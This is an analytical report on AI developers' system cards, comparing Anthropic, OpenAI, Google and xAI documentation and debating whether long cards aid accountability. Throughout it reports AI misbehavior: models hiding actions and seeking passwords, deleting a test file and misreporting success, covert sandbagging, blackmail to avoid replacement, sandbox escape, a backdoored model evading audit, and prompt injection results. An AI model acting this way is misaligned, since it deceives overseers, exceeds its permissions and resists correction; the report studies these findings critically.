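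The audit is less reliable for the worst behavior. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes searched for passwords they were not supposed to have, or hid what they had done. Anthropic learned how serious this was by monitoring its own employees' use of the model. The audit had missed how serious it was because simulated sessions rarely resemble long sessions on a real computer network. A 24-hour review, which Anthropic had introduced for this model and held before most staff could use it, had missed this too.

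The pages on internals describe results from tools that translate activity inside the model into words or labeled concepts. In one example, a training task required the model to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but one tool produced phrases about graders and penalties throughout the episode. A second tool showed signs that the model knew it was breaking the rules, but no signs of concern about a grader. Anthropic attributed that difference to the second tool's limits. The company did not test whether the hidden concern changed what the model did.

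### Model welfare

Anthropic gives two reasons for assessing its models' welfare. The company is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences that matter morally, and it thinks the question is becoming more pressing. It also thinks distress could make a model misbehave, which gives readers some reason to look at the welfare pages even if they consider the moral question meaningless. In tests where Mythos Preview failed repeatedly, an internal pattern associated with desperation grew stronger, then dropped once the model cheated.

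Much of the section consists of interviews. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to interview Mythos Preview roughly 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Mythos Preview's ratings of its feelings were mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, mildly positive in 33.8% and neutral in 20.9%. Its answers were consistently negative about abusive users and about having no say in its training. Every interview included statements of great uncertainty about its moral status, and 83% included a warning that its training might have made its answers unreliable.

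Anthropic compared such answers with readings from emotion probes, which measure how strongly the model's internal activity matches the pattern for a concept such as sadness. In most earlier models, the probes measured about as much sadness when the model was asked about its own situation as when a user described mild distress. They measured clearly less in Mythos Preview. But the probes pick up the emotions of anyone in the text, including the user, and Anthropic warned against treating the readings as evidence of experience.

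Two outside assessments fill the last four pages. Eleos AI Research found that the model consistently asked for lasting memory, more knowledge about itself and a weaker tendency to hedge. The psychiatrist found that the model had a relatively healthy personality, with worries about being alone and about its identity. The psychiatry lasted 20 hours, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

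Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was probably its "most psychologically settled" model. The evidence for this is weak because Anthropic also trains the model's character. Models' ratings of their own feelings had improved sharply with Opus 4.5, when the company changed that training. Interviews would do little to distinguish a contented model from one trained to sound contented, and Anthropic concedes that it is highly uncertain how reliable a model's reports about itself are.

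Observable behavior is a firmer basis for comparing models, because readers can use it whatever they think about a model's feelings. One example is "answer thrashing", in which a model tries to write a particular word but keeps writing another. Anthropic estimated that this happened 70% less often in training than with Opus 4.6.

### Capabilities, impressions and the appendix

The capabilities part begins with several pages on contamination, where test questions leak into the training data and may inflate the scores. The benchmark results take up little space, and three of them fit on page 191. The results support the claim that the model was a large improvement over Opus 4.6.

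The Impressions section includes two pages on what the model does when a user repeatedly sends it only "hi". The section's excerpts show the model's manner better than a score could, but Anthropic's staff chose them, so they don't show how often the model behaves that way. The day after publication, Anthropic removed one quotation because it had come from another model, Opus 4.6, a mistake readers had little chance of noticing.

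The appendix starts with 17 pages on refusals, users' wellbeing, bias and the safety of agents. The Opus 4.5 card spent 21 pages on similar subjects, so Anthropic shortened this material only a little when it moved it to the appendix. The appendix also includes the prompt injection results. Moving those makes less sense, because having few users does little to protect a model that works on its own with real code. The remaining ten pages contain detailed results of the welfare interviews, the list of blocked web addresses and a note on test software.

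### How other developers arrange their documents

OpenAI organized its 2023 GPT-4 card by kind of harm, while Anthropic organized the Mythos Preview card mostly by kind of assessment. As a result, privacy and effects on jobs, which each had a heading in the GPT-4 card, do not appear in the Mythos Preview contents list.

OpenAI's newer cards have changed too. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* goes through OpenAI's spring 2026 card for that model section by section. The contents list of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how Google arranges its material.

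| | GPT-4 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Among twelve risk headings | First, from page 16 | Section 9, after the everyday tests | From page 21, after the safeguards |
| Refusals of ordinary harmful requests | Examples throughout | Appendix | First, in section 3 | Scores in the separate model card |
| Alignment | An outside test of whether the model could copy itself | 91 pages | Section 7 | Under loss of control, from page 90 |
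| A distinctive part | Effects on jobs | Staff impressions | A section on health | 15 pages on manipulation |

The GPT-5.5 card starts with problems that ordinary users meet. It reports tests of whether the model deletes data by mistake and whether it asks for confirmation before a payment. For the alignment section, OpenAI reran representative prompts with the new model. This kind of test is good for judging everyday behavior, but it produces few serious cases. OpenAI found 21 clear ones, and its automatic detector caught 20. When borderline cases were included, for a total of 63, the detector caught 69%.

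OpenAI seems to have a standard layout for these cards. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers refusals, robustness and health in the same order, between pages 3 and 7.

Google describes its safeguards before its tests. It gives the three kinds of misuse nearly the same subheadings, including threat models, an assessment against the threshold, outside testing and conclusions, so it is easy to find the same information for each. Cyberattacks get seven pages, as many as in the Mythos Preview card, and manipulation gets more. Neither Anthropic's card nor OpenAI's has a main section on manipulation.

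Model welfare appears mainly in Anthropic's system cards. Mowshowitz covers no GPT-5.5 section on it, and it is not one of the three assessments he lists as new in Google's report.

All three developers cover dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, and misbehavior by the model itself. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published on the same day as the Mythos Preview card, covers them too. But the tests can be very different. xAI reports that prompt injections succeeded at a rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, a public benchmark. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own test, which the card does not describe in detail. A reader can't tell from those two numbers which model is safer.

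### Separating new findings from standing text

Standing text is wording that a developer carries over from card to card. Examples from Anthropic include its paragraphs on its web crawler and contract workers, and its description of the Usage Policy, which it included in the Mythos Preview card even though few people could use the model. Text can also repeat within a single card, as when the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 appear twice within about three pages.

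A reader who recognizes the opening of such a passage and skips ahead can easily miss small changes. The evaluation sections of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, open with the same sentence. The next sentence also begins the same way except for the model's name, but halfway through, the first card describes measures such as adding safeguards, while the second describes safety training.

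A good way to find what changed between two cards is to compare their contents lists for added or removed headings. The text sometimes identifies changes too. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic marks several methods as new and labels many observations as similar to those for earlier models. It also lists the biology tests it dropped and explains why. Some had become too easy by the time of Opus 4.5, expert red teaming had replaced one, and another had problems with its tasks and scoring. Without such a note, readers can easily miss that a test was dropped.

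Numbers need more care, since a score can change when the model has not. Anthropic found that a software bug had limited how much text some models could use in the AI research tasks, so it retested Opus 4.6 and published updated scores. It also corrected grading errors in Cybench and warned that the results might not match those in earlier cards. It is therefore safer to compare two models within the newest card than to take one number from each card. A new measure may have no earlier results to compare with. In about 29% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, but it had not applied this method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether the problem is growing.

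Readers should also check that they have the latest copy. In August 2025, Anthropic published corrected results for a set of impossible coding tasks in an addendum for Opus 4.1, and it later corrected them in a revised version of the Claude 4 card. The original file from May still has the wrong numbers.

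## The view that long cards are a valuable public record

People who defend long system cards point out that outsiders have only what the developer publishes, while the developer has the model, the test results and the training records. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes these documents as part of what makes a frontier model "publicly answerable", even though the most decisive evidence stays inside the company.

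Google gave a similar reason in its long report on Gemini 4 Argon, citing accountability to the public. Anthropic also planned to use the findings in the Mythos Preview card itself when it released later models and designed their safeguards.

The most detailed case for long cards comes from people who read them closely, especially Zvi Mowshowitz. He often complains about long cards in his reviews, but he prefers them to short ones.

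### The alternative to a long card

When the Future of Life Institute compared developers in July 2025, one model's documentation was a 22-page technical report that didn't cover safety evaluations. Google's card for a Gemini 2.5 model had 17 pages, including about two on ordinary safety tests, eight on severe risks and half a page on outside testing. Google also linked to a separate 45-page paper on two of its evaluations. The Gemini card gave readers much less to examine than Anthropic's Claude 4 card.

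Mowshowitz made the same comparison in spring 2026, when he reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card soon after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. He called OpenAI's card "stingy" and thought it showed a lack of curiosity. He was not confident that its tests would have revealed a new alignment problem or dangerous capability. He still judged the model unlikely to pose big new risks, but he based this mostly on his overall impression, including early users' reactions. This is a good argument for longer cards, because even an expert had to rely on impressions when the card gave little detail.

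Mowshowitz greeted Google's 14-page card and 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which were closer to what he wanted, with "This is The Way". But he found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. Drawing on the extra pages, he accused Google of switching between two older models as the comparison so that the new one always won, most clearly on flattery of the user.

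### What specialists find in the detail

A developer decides which results to emphasize, and a specialist may think a different one matters more. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that the model had done well on all but one of the automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons. The exception was a test of designing DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make it to order. Mythos Preview did worse on this test than two older and weaker models. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should have suspected sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and investigated it. Anthropic included three pages on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations, but they come more than 70 pages later. A summary could have left out the exception, and then nobody outside the company would have thought to ask about it.

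Readers can also do their own calculations from published results. Mowshowitz used the average of about four critical errors in the virus protocol trial to estimate that about 2% of attempts with Mythos Preview would have none, a rate that becomes worrying if someone can keep trying. The estimate assumes that errors occur at random, and he pointed out that the chance of success could be zero if everyone makes the same few errors. Still, a 2% chance is easier to think about than an average of four errors, and he could not have estimated it if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

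Long cards can also help fill gaps in short ones. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.4's score was too high for the test to be realistic. He turned to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card, which gave results for GPT-5.4 on a different test, and concluded that GPT-5.5 was probably about as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 or modestly worse. He would like every developer to run all the tests that any developer runs, so that readers don't have to piece comparisons together.

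He also noticed that OpenAI had left GPT-5.4-Pro out of its charts. GPT-5.5-Pro, a version that uses far more computing power, did much better than GPT-5.4 on many dangerous-capability evaluations. Without results for GPT-5.4-Pro, readers could not tell how much of the difference came from the new model and how much from the extra computing power.

Criticism of this kind can get an answer from the developer. Mowshowitz objected that Google had relied partly on a test with no published scores to rule out a dangerous level of hacking skill in Gemini 3 Pro. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised this with Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, in the June 2026 interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. Shah said the test was still being developed. He was confident that it was good enough to support the decision, but he did not want to publish details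 that would soon change. Without the scores, readers still have to trust his judgement.

### Comparing cards over time

A dated series of cards lets readers compare a developer's latest account with its earlier ones. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, a change that readers of the newest card alone would have had no reason to suspect.

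The same comparison showed that some results had worsened. The UK government's AI institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, and resistance to prompt injection had declined. Anthropic included these results in its card, but Simula thought it reported them quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula still credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about test contamination and how rival models compare.

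Mowshowitz used older cards to spot a change in Anthropic's reasoning that would not have been visible without them. When Anthropic surveyed employees about Opus 4.5, none thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic said the answers were consistent with the model not being able to replace such a researcher. Mowshowitz objected that earlier cards had asked whether the evidence ruled the possibility out, which is a harder test to pass. Anthropic also relied on its daily experience with the model, so the survey did not settle the matter.

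Developers sometimes write cards with later comparison in mind. Anthropic kept outdated AI research tests in the Fable 5 card for this purpose, as it had in the Mythos Preview card, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

That review also describes the clearest case of a published detail leading to a reversal. Anthropic disclosed in the card that Fable 5 would sometimes deliberately give less effective help with developing frontier models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many users were furious, and within 48 hours Anthropic apologized and announced that the model would visibly hand such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Users could hardly have found the original safeguard without the disclosure, because it was designed to be invisible. But Mowshowitz thought that placing the disclosure deep inside the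 card further damaged trust. His review quotes the original passage, so the abandoned policy remains on record.

Shah sees a drawback in the expectation that results will be comparable between reports. If Google published full details of an unfinished test, it would have to explain in the next report why the old results were not comparable with the new ones. Google also made its biological and chemical evaluations more rigorous between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and Shah admitted that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such improvements from moving the goalposts. This is a reason to explain changes in the card, because readers who have both the old test and the reason for replacing it can judge the change themselves.

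### Finishing tests before release

A card due on launch day also gives people inside the company a deadline for finishing the tests they want to report. If they skip the prompt injection tests, for example, anyone who has read the previous card can notice the gap. Anthropic always includes a section on how it decided to release the model, so someone has to write that decision down and connect it to the results.

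Shah thinks such deadlines can make tests worse. Companies want to launch as soon as a model is ready, so a test that must come before launch has to be quick. He argues that capabilities improve fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so a developer that sets its warning threshold well below the level of real danger can rely on tests of the previous model, or on tests from a month earlier.

However, Shah makes an exception for how a model tends to behave, which can change a lot with small changes late in training. If the case for safety depends on the model being well behaved, he thinks the developer needs to test the new model before release. His objection therefore applies mostly to dangerous-capability evaluations. The argument for a deadline still largely holds for the alignment assessment, the longest part of many recent Anthropic cards.

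Some risks also begin before the launch deadline, when the company starts using the model internally. Shah thinks a misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it has more permissions, than outside. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and published the card six weeks later.

### Whether enough people read the cards

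The cards' value as a public record depends on people reading them, and one objection is that hardly anyone does. In an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz referred to "the 20 people like me who read the model card". Even he skipped parts of the Fable 5 card that had changed little.

A few readers can be enough if they are good and publish what they find. Shah especially admires Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety. Shah says Stein-Perlman spends perhaps half his working time reading all the model cards and safety reports and picking out individual sentences to support his ratings.

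Shah regards Google's safety report mainly as a formal statement that the company has found the model safe to release. He would prefer that outside auditors check that finding, with access to the test examples and the grading. But he is unsure whether such audits are politically feasible at present, and suggests ratings like Stein-Perlman's as a substitute. Those ratings depend on detailed published documents, so the substitute needs something like the long card. An arrangement that relies on one person working part-time is also fragile.

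Expert readers make mistakes, and public reviews let others correct them. Mowshowitz put an extra "not" into the central question of his argument about the employee survey, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his review pointed out that this reversed the meaning. A more serious correction concerned a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in a companion document to the Mythos Preview card. In about 8% of training episodes, the software that assigns rewards had access to the model's written reasoning. Rewarding a model this way may teach it to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. Mowshowitz first thought the error nearly destroyed the value of that reasoning as evidence. After others argued with him, he decided he had overreacted, though he still considered the error serious and suggested retraining a smaller model without it to measure its effect.

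### Whether the findings reach anyone else

Most people learn about a card from someone else's summary. Two days after the Mythos Preview card came out, 80,000 Hours (2026) recorded *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a 21-minute episode summarizing 303 pages of documents. The episode covered the model's hacking skills and its ability to recognize tests and hide its thoughts. Ars Technica called the card "a fascinating document" and put the psychiatric assessment in its headline.

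Journalists may prefer a psychiatrist's report to a table of virology scores, so the findings that spread most widely may not be those that matter most for safety. Shah doubts that even professional readers need much detail. Policy specialists have told him they valued the details of Google's evaluations, but when he asked about a paper with more detail, most had not heard of it. He took this as a sign that the details did not really matter to them. Wiblin's simpler explanation was that people read the card because they are excited about the new model and do not go on to read papers. If he is right, policy specialists are much more likely to see details in the card than in a separate paper.

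### Whether developers stay candid

The hardest assumption to defend is that developers will remain frank as more people read their cards. A company that expects journalists, critics and regulators to examine every sentence has reason to write defensively. Shah also worries that if outsiders reward visible effort, a company can boast of spending 1,000 hours on tests whose results it ignored. He thinks the pressure to display commitment leaves him less free to explain what he believes matters for safety. Wiblin replied on behalf of the critics that they have to predict how a company will behave when its models are more dangerous, and can judge only by how open it is now.

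Mowshowitz thinks companies do not benefit from concealment for long. He gave the example of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that he calls a "lying liar". If a card had declared o3 honest, he said, ordinary users would have discovered otherwise within two days, and the company would have angered the few people who read cards closely. This argument is convincing for faults that users run into every day, but much less so for biological weapons. In the same interview, Mowshowitz warned that harm may go from not visible to very serious with little in between, so the public might not discover a misleading claim in time.

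Anthropic has published some findings that reflect badly on the company. According to Mowshowitz, the companion document to the Mythos Preview card describes how Anthropic trained a model to misbehave only when it saw a particular trigger, then failed to catch that model with its own alignment audit. After the card came out, Drake Thomas, who worked on it at Anthropic, said publicly that his early drafts had been blunter about the company's safety processes and asked critics to point out other misleading passages.

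In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It also disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw in a closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, and an outside partner had seen it happen, so it was fairly easy to admit. The admission about honesty is better evidence of candour, because it concerns a fault in a product Anthropic was launching.

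## The view that long cards only give an appearance of openness

Even a 200-page system card can be disclosure theater, meaning that it looks open but doesn't let readers check the company's most important claims or act on them. Critics who make this point accept that long cards contain more facts than short ones. They object that the added facts often don't help anyone test the company's conclusions, while the length makes the company look open.

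Critics often treat four charges as one: that length hides important results, that developers choose the tests and comparisons, that their conclusions rest on judgement outsiders cannot retrace, and that the card is publicity. One charge can be true of a card when the others are not. For example, a six-page card can rest entirely on private judgement, and a card written honestly can still be too long.

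### Results lost in the volume

Six days after Anthropic published the 244-page Mythos Preview card, Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that he had to dig out its seven pages on cybersecurity. He considered two results on the last of those seven pages to be the real threat assessment. The model had failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network, and it had found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

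Ottenheimer's best evidence concerns the Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of attempts, but in only 4.4% without the two easiest bugs. Three security organizations then published an emergency briefing with several well-known contributors. According to Ottenheimer, it repeated the higher figure and left out the lower one.

The omission is striking because these were specialists writing about their own field. But the two charts are on consecutive pages of the card, so a shorter card might not have helped. The briefing also repeated "181 working exploits", the wording of Anthropic's blog post, and may have relied more on the post than on the card.

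Friendlier readers have also noticed that some findings are deep inside the documents. In *How scary is Claude Mythos*, the host promised to go through what was "buried" in them. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use an "overlooked" detail. In both cases a specialist found the material, which suggests that length slows expert readers more than it prevents them from finding things.

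### The developer's choice of tests and comparisons

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview included no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. Security teams have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Beating an older Claude model shows progress at Anthropic, but that comparison doesn't let defenders judge how much the new model adds to what they and their attackers already have.

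A flattering comparison in this case would make the model look more dangerous. With most dangerous-capability evaluations, critics worry that the model will look less dangerous than it is. Scores depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies do this badly and so underestimate their models' capabilities.

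One of Stein-Perlman's examples uses part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but he thought it should have explained why.

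Stein-Perlman also described Meta's cyber tests, where other researchers raised one score from 5% to 100% by using better elicitation. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that a score can change greatly with the test method, but they don't show how often companies get it badly wrong.

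Naming an outside tester doesn't necessarily make a card more open. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

### Conclusions that readers cannot retrace

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes how companies draw conclusions from test results. In spring 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not reached its High level. But its reasoning model o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why such scores left o3 below High, or what score would have reached that level.

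Anthropic's Claude 4 card had similar gaps. It mentioned thresholds for many of the biology tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined the result. For one set of simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He thought this would be easy, while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

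*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* sets nearly the same standard, which is that readers should be able to see how test results lead to a risk classification. Anthropic had met part of this standard by April 2026. Its Mythos Preview card gives thresholds for the expert grades and the virus trial, although critics still dispute where such thresholds lie.

The same card also relies on evidence that even a longer card could hardly convey to the public. Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and the company had to judge whether AI was already speeding up its research. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the improvement to human researchers. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Some outside reviewers received more information. Anthropic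 also wrote that it based its verdict on automated research mostly on daily use of the model, and that this basis was hard to explain to others.

The admission is candid, and a company has good reason not to publish research methods that rivals could copy, but readers still have to trust the conclusion. Since the missing evidence is confidential, independent reviewers with access to it would help far more than a longer explanation.

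One commenter who replied to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why companies would ever do what Stein-Perlman wanted, since failing companies report only what benefits them until they collapse. He thought the reports were mostly virtue signaling, but added that outsiders can check many of the claims when models are publicly available. Most outsiders could not check claims about Mythos Preview this way.

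Another commenter brought up the tests in which Opus 4 blackmailed developers who tried to replace it. The story had spread widely, but the commenter could find only a few lines about it in the card. Stein-Perlman answered that it wasn't obvious what further details would help. His post was about capability tests because companies said their safety claims depended on those, not on the alignment assessment. Anthropic later published a separate study of this kind of behavior. Developers have since also made claims about how reliable their alignment assessments are. Redwood Research thinks system cards overstate that reliability.

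### Cards as publicity

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the same forum, argues that companies' model releases and documentation are advertising, meant mainly to attract customers and investors. It criticizes Rob Wiblin's summary of the Mythos Preview documents as mostly an uncritical restatement of Anthropic's claims. The post also suggests that Anthropic was publicizing a model people couldn't use to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* takes a similar view.

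Ottenheimer pointed to the funding of Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations and $100 million in credits for using the model. The partners' launch statements praised the project, but none confirmed a particular bug.

Anthropic benefits when people believe that its model is uniquely powerful, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of its claims. *Against credulous AI hype* accepts that this doesn't make the claims false. The charge also fits the launch material better than the card, which includes the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% and the two failures that Ottenheimer quoted. An advertisement would be unlikely to include these. In the same article as Khlaaf's criticism, the commentator Ajder said he did not see "security theatre" and found the claims substantial.

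### Seven pages on the reason for withholding a model

Ottenheimer's article makes all four charges, specifically enough to check. He argued that Anthropic had withheld a model as too dangerous based on seven pages, with no comparison baseline and no independent reproduction. He called the security story "ALL marketing and basically no evidence".

He counted the pages correctly, but Anthropic put many of its findings in the accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The table compares his main points with both documents.

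| Ottenheimer's point | In the card | In the technical post | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only seven pages on the danger | Correct, with a link to the post | A long account of bugs and attacks | True of the card, not of all that Anthropic published |
| No count of new vulnerabilities | None | "Thousands", mostly undisclosed | The number rests on a small reviewed sample |
| No baseline | Earlier Claude models | Earlier Claude models and a few bugs that other tools missed | No systematic comparison with existing tools |
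| No independent reproduction | Tests by unnamed outside partners | A few bugs public, most withheld | Largely true at launch |
| The Firefox result depends on two bugs | Stated, with a second test | 181 successes, without this qualification | A fair criticism of the post |
| The model fails against good defenses | Two failures by an early version | Successful attacks on patched systems | Too sweeping |

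Anthropic's count of thousands of bugs is the weakest of its figures. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that rate to the rest. However, Anthropic sends the bugs it considers most severe to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the bugs, and Anthropic withheld the details of the others to protect users. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from files, which will let it prove later that it had the files in April. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents and that some claims are hard to verify.

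The comparison with earlier Claude models is much stronger. In one experiment, Anthropic ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

To compare the model with existing tools, the post gives individual cases, such as a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers had missed in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Such a case shows that the model can find something new, but it doesn't show whether a security team would find more bugs by spending the same money on the model or on a fuzzer.

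Ottenheimer made mistakes of his own. He claimed that Mythos Preview could not be distinguished from Sonnet 4.6 without the two easy Firefox bugs, but he gave no calculation, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still did better. He also quoted Anthropic as admitting that Sonnet recognized the same two bugs, but he left out the words just before the quotation, in which Anthropic calls this a hypothesis based on a few transcripts. Finally, he argued that Mythos Preview was favored because it had 10 attempts at each Cybench puzzle while older models had 30, but fewer attempts make an average noisier without pushing it up.

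He cited AISLE, a security startup, as an independent refutation. AISLE showed eight small models a flaw that Anthropic had publicized in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. But AISLE started with a known bug, while Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files to find it and then written a working attack without help.

Better outside evidence came in June, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. Most of them tested writing exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from developers, so the index isn't fully independent of them. Epoch AI also found that the released version was much stronger than an early one, which makes the early version's failures on page 53 less reassuring.

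Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search for them had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Ottenheimer was therefore wrong to call the advance a rounding error, but he was right to complain about missing comparisons. Their absence matters most for finding flaws, where older models and tools were already good. An outsider could not work out from either Anthropic document how much Mythos Preview added.

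### What older criticism of disclosure adds

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made a broader case against disclosure in a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Lawmakers often require businesses and professionals to give people information before they make a decision, as with mortgage papers and medical consent forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that this usually fails because people don't read the information, don't understand it or can't use it well. Each document may be too long, and people also receive too many.

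This argument applies almost fully to ordinary users of AI, few of whom will read 200 pages before asking a chatbot a question. DBTA's *Is Transparency the New T&C?* compares published model cards to the terms and conditions that accompany software. The argument is weaker for expert readers, who are trained to understand a card and can warn everyone else. They still face the problem of accumulation, because new cards come out so often. Unlike a borrower who can refuse a mortgage, an expert who finds a serious problem in a card usually can't stop the release.

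*Seeing without Knowing*, an article by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford first published in 2016, argues that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold anyone accountable for it. Information may change nothing if the people who receive it have no power to act. A company can also hide things by releasing a great deal of information at once. Even when outsiders can see a system's parts, they may not understand how it behaves.

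Their argument applies to experts better than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's, because it doesn't assume that readers are inattentive or untrained. Stein-Perlman read the reports closely and still couldn't reconstruct the companies' reasoning. But readers sometimes have power. Angry customers got Anthropic to reverse its hidden limits on Fable 5, though customers are much less likely to notice a weak test for biological weapons or organize against it.

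The Shorenstein Center, a research center at Harvard, defends transparency as a means to other ends. It argues that disclosure can clarify who is responsible for a system's behavior, help stop harms sooner and give injured people legal recourse. This is compatible with Ananny and Crawford's point, since each benefit requires someone able to act on the information.

In *AI System Disclosures*, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, considers standard, regular disclosure more useful for accountability than disclosure at the company's discretion. A standard list of required comparisons could have made it obvious, on the day the Mythos Preview card appeared, that the card didn't compare the model with existing security tools.

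## The view that the form should change

Since 2025, several research groups have drawn up standard lists of what a developer should report. They think system cards lack a common structure and a defined reader, and that people arguing over length miss these more basic faults.

Campsie and colleagues found system cards hard to compare when they examined them in September 2026. Some cards consisted largely of capability benchmarks, while others gave more room to safety tests or the release decision. Two developers could each publish long tables of results with few tests in common. Even when both reported the same benchmark, they might have used different tasks from it, given their models different tools or allowed different amounts of reasoning.

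The second fault is that a card gives the same text to readers who need different amounts of detail. A virologist wants to know how graders scored a laboratory protocol, while a government official may only want to know how sure the developer is of its conclusion and who has checked it. One text for both can easily give the virologist too little detail and the official too much.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

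In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

| Group | What the developer has to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would matter, and a sample question with an answer |
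| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how grading worked and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Performance | The main scores, their margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no such comparison |
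| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to study the results, and any disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a longer one for full credit. For human graders, the minimum is to report their qualifications and any institution they belong to. For full credit, the company must also report how many graders there were and how it recruited them.

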